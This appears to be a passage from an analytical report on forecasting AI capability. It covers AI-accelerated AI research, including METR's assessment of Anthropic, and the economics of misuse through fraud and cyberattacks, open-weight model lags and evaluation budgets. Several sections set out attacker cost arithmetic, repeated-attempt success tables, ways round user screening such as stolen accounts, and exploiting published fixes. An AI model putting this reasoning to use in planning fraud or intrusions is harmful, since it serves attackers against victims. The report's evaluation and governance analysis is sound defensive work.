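In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is A · K_inf / c, where K_inf is the computing power for inference, c is the computing that one AI researcher needs, and A is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms. This is the formula for worker-equivalents with chips in place of dollars. Better algorithms raise A, which provides more researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. The speed of improvement is

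dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress, λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel, and θ (theta) is a constant. If σ is above one, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds one, which studies of other kinds of software suggest is possible. If σ is below one, the ceiling on F stops the loop, and progress explodes only if φ alone exceeds one. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

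They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing can easily replace labour, the laboratories should have used much more computing per employee as a result. The estimate of σ is the percentage by which computing per employee rose for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing. It was 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of experiments is not a major obstacle.

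A second version gave the opposite result. Experiments on a small model may not show what will work on a large one, so Whitfill and Wu measured research computing by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew. The estimate of σ was then −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

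Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in every year, so the second estimate depends entirely on how the number of employees changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. Calculating the price of computing another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, from above one to below one, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar.

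The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, Wu and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. This shows that experiments use a lot of computing, but not how much progress would suffer if laboratories had to choose them more carefully.

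In a reply to a newsletter reader, Epoch AI argues that forecasters should ask how much computing for experiments and training matters, rather than whether it will be a bottleneck. The table supports this, since research can speed up at most 16-fold when σ is 0.8 but only twofold when σ is 0.5. Both values rule out research accelerating endlessly from more labour alone, but a σ of 0.8 would still allow a very large change in a few years.

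Other researchers have estimated whether returns to software research are high enough for an explosion if labour can replace experiments. Progress accelerates when returns exceed one. The estimates that Tadepalli collects include 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, and 1.89 for language models, from Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI. These estimates make an explosion plausible, but they don't resolve the objection, because experiments grew along with labour during the periods they cover.

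The NanoGPT contestants needed few chips. The two whom METR interviewed had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on a training run before it can tell whether a change to how it trains its largest models helps. Labour can probably replace experiments more easily in work on inference, where tests are cheap, than in the design of new large models.

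### Progress at Anthropic

Evidence from inside a lab can avoid some of these problems, because it measures how fast models are improving with the effects of all bottlenecks included. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

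METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

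Other analyses of the same index give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

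Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the best available evidence on whether experiments limit progress. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question.

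A doubling of the overall pace may still be consistent with agents barely improving NanoGPT, because the Anthropic assessment is more recent, covers unreleased models and includes people working with AI. A company can also use AI on many easier problems where simple improvements remain, whereas contestants had already made NanoGPT's training more than 20 times faster, and some of the latest records had come from AI.

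The assessment shows that forecasters of AI research should measure the peak inside laboratories. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing than outsiders do. Even if that offhand figure is far too high, a laboratory can work much closer to the plateau of its best model than an ordinary customer can.

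METR's figures don't show how much of the speed-up comes from better models and how much from running more copies. A laboratory that doubled its inference budget and one that trained a better model could get the same rise in test scores. METR would have to publish the amount of inference that Anthropic uses for research and the cost of each unit of work to separate the two effects.

The doubling matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

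In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

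A doubled pace doesn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham, who also works at METR, estimated with colleagues in September that self-sustaining acceleration would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual rise at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, each improvement in AI helped research too little to produce another improvement of the same size. But they also found that the rate was rising, and they made the estimate before METR published its assessment.

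### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's assessment changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. The group forecasts when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which they all expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

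They calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's main estimate is a 90% increase in the rate of progress, and 80% of that is 72%. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model had given a probability of under 4% for a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026.

In half of the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. The median date was later among futures that also had a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because these tend to have slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

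Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The CES function shows one reason. If computing for experiments is fixed and has the same weight as labour, raising research effort to 1.7 times its original level takes about 2.5 times as much labour when σ is 2.58, 2.9 times as much when σ is 1, and 5.7 times as much when σ is 0.5. When σ is near zero, no amount of labour is enough. METR's finding is therefore evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, unless AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

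The quantities in the forecast belong to different curves. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing which ideas to test, depends on peak capability, because running more copies of an AI with poor taste only produces more poor experiments. One of the extrapolations continues the recent growth in research taste. Another uses the share of research tasks that AI can do, which also depends mainly on capability, although a company won't automate a task if the AI costs more than a person.

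*Labour uplift*, how much more productive AI makes researchers, depends on both curves. A researcher may get twice as much done because the model has improved or because the company now lets each employee run 50 copies at once. Extrapolating from past uplift assumes that both kinds of growth will continue. If the company runs short of chips, the number of copies may stop growing even while the model improves.

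The group's full model also includes the effect of automation on the pace of research, which depends directly on the number of copies. Automated labour depends on how much inference the company can run and how much each unit of work needs. Research taste affects how useful that labour is, and the supply of chips limits how many of its ideas the company can test. Forecasters should therefore not assume that ten times as many copies would make progress ten times as fast.

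The new dates are only as reliable as the figure of 1.7. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, which is METR's figure for all developers together, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.3. At the low end of METR's range, the contribution is about 1.24, close to what Lifland and colleagues assumed for May. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn of possible errors in the modelling. Their forecast is a serious reason to expect automated research sooner, but the agreement among its methods on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic's own data.

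## Which curve should forecasts of misuse use?

The right curve depends on the kind of attack and on which models the attacker can get. Fraud and other misuse that is profitable only in bulk depend on affordable capability, because the average attempt has to cost less than it brings in. A well-funded group with a single important target can pay for peak capability. But the companies that own the best models screen their users, and attackers who can't get past the screening have to wait for open-weight models, which are roughly three to seven months behind.

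### Who could carry out an attack?

Suppose a kind of misuse requires capability c. The number of actors who could carry it out at date t is

N(c, t) = the number of actors who want to cause the harm, can pay P(c, t), and can get past the restrictions on access

A forecaster can't estimate the three shares separately and multiply them, because the conditions are correlated. A hostile state has plenty of money and may also be able to steal a model or train its own, while a lone criminal may have neither money nor access.

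Restrictions also change the price an actor faces. If every company with a closed model bans the actor, the relevant price is the lowest one among open-weight models that reach c. If none do, the actor can't buy the capability on any budget.

Harm can grow even if N stays the same. When the price falls tenfold, an attacker who could already pay can make ten times as many attempts for the same money.

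### The access effect and the performance effect

When AI gets cheaper, more people gain capabilities that only a few had before, and the richest actors gain capabilities that nobody had. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the *access effect* and the *performance effect*. They adapted the idea from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe on AI that learns from less data. In this report's notation, the access effect is a fall in P(c, t) and the performance effect is a rise in C(b, t).

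Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to recognise images at a certain standard cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They imagine a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches a given dangerous capability first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has a more powerful model. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives those companies a chance to find them, if they test for them, before anyone else can use them.

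There are exceptions. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as training GPT-3, so small groups could be among the first to build a dangerous specialised model of that kind. The leaders also lose their advantage once models do a task almost perfectly, because a bigger budget then adds little and everyone else catches up.

Most people who misuse AI don't train their own models, so the cost that matters to them is the cost of inference. When a developer publishes a model's weights, someone who could never have paid to train the model can download it the same day, and the developer can't take it back.

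### Fraud and rare attacks

Bulk fraud is sensitive to the price of inference because most attempts fail. A hypothetical scam might earn $500 from one target in 10,000, or five cents per target on average. If a convincing conversation costs 20 cents of inference, the scam loses money. A model twice as persuasive at the same price raises the income to ten cents per target, which is still too little. If the price instead falls tenfold, to two cents, the original scam makes a profit of three cents per target, and $1,000 pays for 50,000 conversations instead of 5,000.

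Cheaper inference doesn't reduce a fraudster's other costs, such as moving the stolen money, just as it doesn't reduce an employer's checking costs. Further price cuts therefore eventually make little difference. Fraud doesn't need the newest models if older ones already write convincing messages, so a forecaster should look at the price of a capability that is a year or two old.

Whether an attempt costs $1,000 or $100 hardly matters to a group with $10 million and one target. The group needs a model that can do the job. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $46. GLM-5.2 kept pace with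 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Almost any attacker could pay $46, so the model's limited ability protected the simulated company.

AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long plans. The simulation also had no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

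The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index from Artificial Analysis. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

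The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. For earlier open models, the lag at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, using its own index.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. But AISI compared these models with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. The closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, then made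 some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

General scores may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. The problems an attacker faces are more like private test questions.

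A developer can also limit a particular skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The best open model overall may therefore not be the most dangerous one. For a forecast of cyberattacks, six to seven months is a better figure than three.

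### When the gap matters more than price

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block harmful requests and ban users. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. Some developers seem to have put little effort into this training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks.

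If screening works, an attacker has to wait until an open-weight model is both good enough and cheap enough. Suppose a closed model first makes an attack possible for $1,000. The price then falls tenfold a year, and 6.5 months later an open-weight model can do the same thing at the price current at that time.

| Attacker's budget | Wait if closed models are available | Wait if only open models are available |
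| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | None | 6.5 months |
| $1,000 | None | 6.5 months |
| $100 | 12 months | 12 months |
| $10 | 24 months | 24 months |

When the open model comes out, the attack costs about $290. For attackers with more money than that, the delay from screening depends only on the gap between open and closed models. Screening doesn't delay the poorest attackers, because an open model comes out long before they can afford the attack.

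An attacker who gets past the screening, for example with a stolen account, faces only the delays in the middle column. Outsiders can't easily tell how many attackers do this. A cautious forecaster should therefore treat the open-weight gap as the longest delay that screening could cause, and expect some attackers to gain access sooner.

Cloud providers could be another checkpoint for the largest open models. Maier gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most users have to rent chips or use a hosting service. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers could check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. This would only help for a while, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best AI within a year.

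### Does expensive inference make open weights safer?

Early in 2025, it seemed possible that open-weight models would become less dangerous because they would cost so much to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered a future in which models stop getting much larger and improve mainly by using more inference on each task. With an ordinary model, the developer pays for most of the ability during training, and anyone who downloads the weights gets it for free. If the ability comes from heavy inference, every user must pay for it again on every task. Open-weight models would then be less useful to both the public and criminals.

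Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which could cost more than training if they use the model at large scale. Heavy inference also limits how many copies can run. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

Ord noted that the argument would not hold if developers instead used expensive inference during training, by having a model reason at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers quickly. The developer would then pay most of the cost, and the new model's weights would be as dangerous as ever. Ord expected to see expensive inference used both in training and in deployment.

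AISI's prices suggest that high inference costs gave little protection by mid-2026. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, each open model cost less to run than the closed model it had caught up with. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. These are advertised prices, and tasks that models always solve are probably the easy ones. The figures also don't measure what the open models would have cost if developers had relied less on inference, which is the comparison in Ord's argument. But attackers care about what they actually pay, which was little for these tasks.

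Ord's argument still holds from when a new capability appears until its price falls to what attackers can pay. Even then, cost limits how widely they can use it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A criminal group could easily pay that for one valuable target. At the same price, one exploit for each of 10,000 programs would cost about $10 million.

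Ord also described how heavy inference could make an apparently harmless model dangerous. At the time, rules in the United States and the European Union singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations respectively. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to increasing training computation by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸, which is above both limits. A state with one target might be able to afford that much inference, but a fraudster with thousands of targets couldn't. The main obstacle, as Ord noted, is that many methods of using more inference stop improving performance long before that point.

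### Software flaws in 2026

Software security offers a test of these ideas, because AI made it much cheaper to find flaws and several organisations count how many flaws attackers use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that a public tracker had recorded 97,664 new flaws by 14 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

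According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws grew, a constant share means that attackers exploited more of them. Applying 1.4% to the tracker's counts gives about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and almost 1,370 by mid-November 2026.

Other counts show a smaller rise.

- Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, the security research unit of the technology company Cisco. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.
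- Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds.

Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's because the organisations define exploitation differently. VulnCheck's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. CyberScoop reported VulnCheck's 2025 count as 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1%, so the 1.4% is only a rough guide to the number of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total grew partly as more organisations became able to register flaws.

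The number of exploited flaws rose in all these counts, but the counts differ on whether it kept up with the number of published flaws, so forecasting attacks from the published total alone would be a mistake. Microsoft published 1,415 security notices in October 2026, up from about 100 a month before June, and by Talos's count attackers had exploited one of the October flaws. Many people who use AI to search for flaws want to fix them, and an attacker needs only a few good ones. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research more than attacks.

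The price of finding flaws doesn't seem to have held most attackers back. Google's researchers think the rise came mainly from attackers making faster use of flaws that were already public. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group exploiting it, and five more had joined in by the end of the week. Attackers may find it easier or cheaper to have AI study a published flaw than to look for a new one.

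None of these figures shows how many attacks would have happened without AI. They also count flaws rather than victims, and one flaw in a popular program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones. Recent totals may be too low because victims don't always notice an attack quickly.

### The defenders' head start

The gap between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare. Companies with the best models can use them to find flaws, or let trusted organisations do so, before attackers have anything as good. Pilz and colleagues expected leading developers to have this advantage repeatedly, because the performance effect keeps them ahead even as older capabilities spread. AISI describes the gap as a short window for preparation. It may be somewhat longer than the published figures because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private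 models.

Some security experts think this advantage is already running out. In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, and agrees that they can't.

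Whether a six-month head start is enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose they need one month to find a flaw, two to fix it and two more for most users to install the fix. They would finish a month before attackers get an equally good open model. If the head start shrinks to four months, attackers will have that model for a month while many users are still unprotected.

Publishing a fix can also end the head start early. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they need only a model that can work backwards from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, rather than one that could have found the flaw itself. In the notation for misuse, publication lowers the capability c that an attack requires, so more actors can suddenly carry it out. For flaws like these, the time users take to install the fix matters more than the six- to seven-month gap between models.

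Defenders keep an advantage in scale even if attackers' models become equally good. Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies can run many more copies of their models, so they could check far more software than a small group could attack.

A better model may not help defenders as much against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. In such a field, a forecaster shouldn't lower the estimated risk much because of the defenders' head start, and controls on what an attacker needs besides AI become more important. They suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would still hinder an attacker who had a capable model for free.

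## Which curve should show whether a model could be dangerous?

A test meant to rule out danger should measure peak capability, because it has to show what a model can't do. If a model fails to break into a simulated network on a budget of a few dollars, it may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens. An agent's success rate matters to an employer, but it can understate the danger from someone attacking a power grid, who may need only one success.

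Falling prices are another reason to look at the peak, since an ability that few people can afford today may soon be cheap. A tester who finds the ability while it is still expensive gives developers and governments time to prepare.

OpenAI applied this standard to its model Astra before release. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the result of further tests 25 days later. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

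### False reassurance from small budgets

Until late 2025, testing models with small token budgets did little to understate their cybersecurity abilities. Most models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mainly raised the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, found that this had changed. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. With a limit of 10 million, the agents would have appeared unable to solve those tasks.

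Even at the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures how the token budget affects models' time horizons on hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about two hours to about 14.

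For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If they grew at a rate 60% faster, they would double every 2.9 months and increase 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. This comparison is rough because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

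A fixed token limit gives agents a full attempt at short tasks but cuts them off on long ones, which include the most worrying kinds of attack. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task and found that a task twice as long takes roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many. No model finished AISI's 32-step simulated network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets don't help on every kind of test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity.

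| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

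The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the two software tests, evaluators already use large token budgets, so there was little left to gain. On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Hacking allows such checks, and on a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

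Newer models tend to gain more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The newer models mostly gained by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently, and only sometimes by using fewer tokens.

It is less clear whether each extra token has become more useful. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but it did find that the largest useful token budget had grown over time. In testing, a token limit high enough for last year's models to plateau may therefore be far too low for this year's.

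### Repeated attempts

Money can also buy more attempts instead of longer ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, since the chance of failing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same model looks almost harmless if judged on a single try.

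The price of an attempt determines how many attempts an actor can afford. The next table shows the chance that someone with $1,000 succeeds at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | $100 an attempt | $10 an attempt | $1 an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When attempts rarely succeed, making them ten times cheaper helps an actor about as much as making the model ten times more reliable. Lower prices can therefore bring the actor close to peak capability even if the model's skill doesn't improve. They also help testers estimate that peak, because the same test budget covers more attempts.

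A few failures are weak evidence of safety. AISI made five attempts at each task. A model with a 1% success rate fails all five 95% of the time, and even a model with a 45% success rate fails all five about 5% of the time. To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 failures in a row. At $10 an attempt, that costs about $3,000 for one task and $212,000 for all 71 hacking exercises.

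The formula assumes that someone can recognise a success. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has opened a network. But someone with 100 designs for a biological weapon, one of which would work, can't identify the working design without difficult and dangerous experiments.

In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, to measure how much recognizing a correct answer matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised a model's score by 25 points with this feedback and by only 9 without it. Even the 9 points overstates the gain without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could tell which one.

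Failures can also expose an attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the overall chance of success is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17%, however much money the attacker has. An attacker who can move on to other targets is harder to stop.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, as the evidence on retries in ordinary work showed, so the formula often overstates the benefit of repetition. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. A tester looking for the peak should try both one long attempt and several shorter ones.

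### What safety frameworks require

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks mostly do not specify a budget for the tests.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced this in 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date. The current version, in effect since July 2026, has no rule on elicitation or test budgets. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with the evidence about their capabilities.

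A test that matches an adversary's effort measures affordable capability, with the budget set at what the adversary can spend. Anthropic's current danger thresholds still depend on who the user is. One covers people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new chemical or biological weapons, and its example of a capable user is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

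Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has an explicit price limit. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which means within a factor of 5. A model that could replace them at ten times their cost wouldn't qualify this way, although Anthropic would still count the threshold as met if AI had dramatically accelerated progress. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same work would come within the limit in under four months, so a tester should report the ability before then.

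OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to a peak standard. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and planned to combine cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more rigorous investigations. One reason for the frequent tests, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, is that the company can now improve a model without a major new training run. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

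These rules may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company tries to give models suitable tools and other aids during tests, so that the results also apply to systems people are likely to build with them. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It asks developers to match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve, and mentions adjusting the amount of inference. Neither document sets a minimum in tokens or dollars, so outsiders have no figure to check a test against.

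### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI came much closer to a model's peak when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company assigned agents running an unreleased model to all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents running at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

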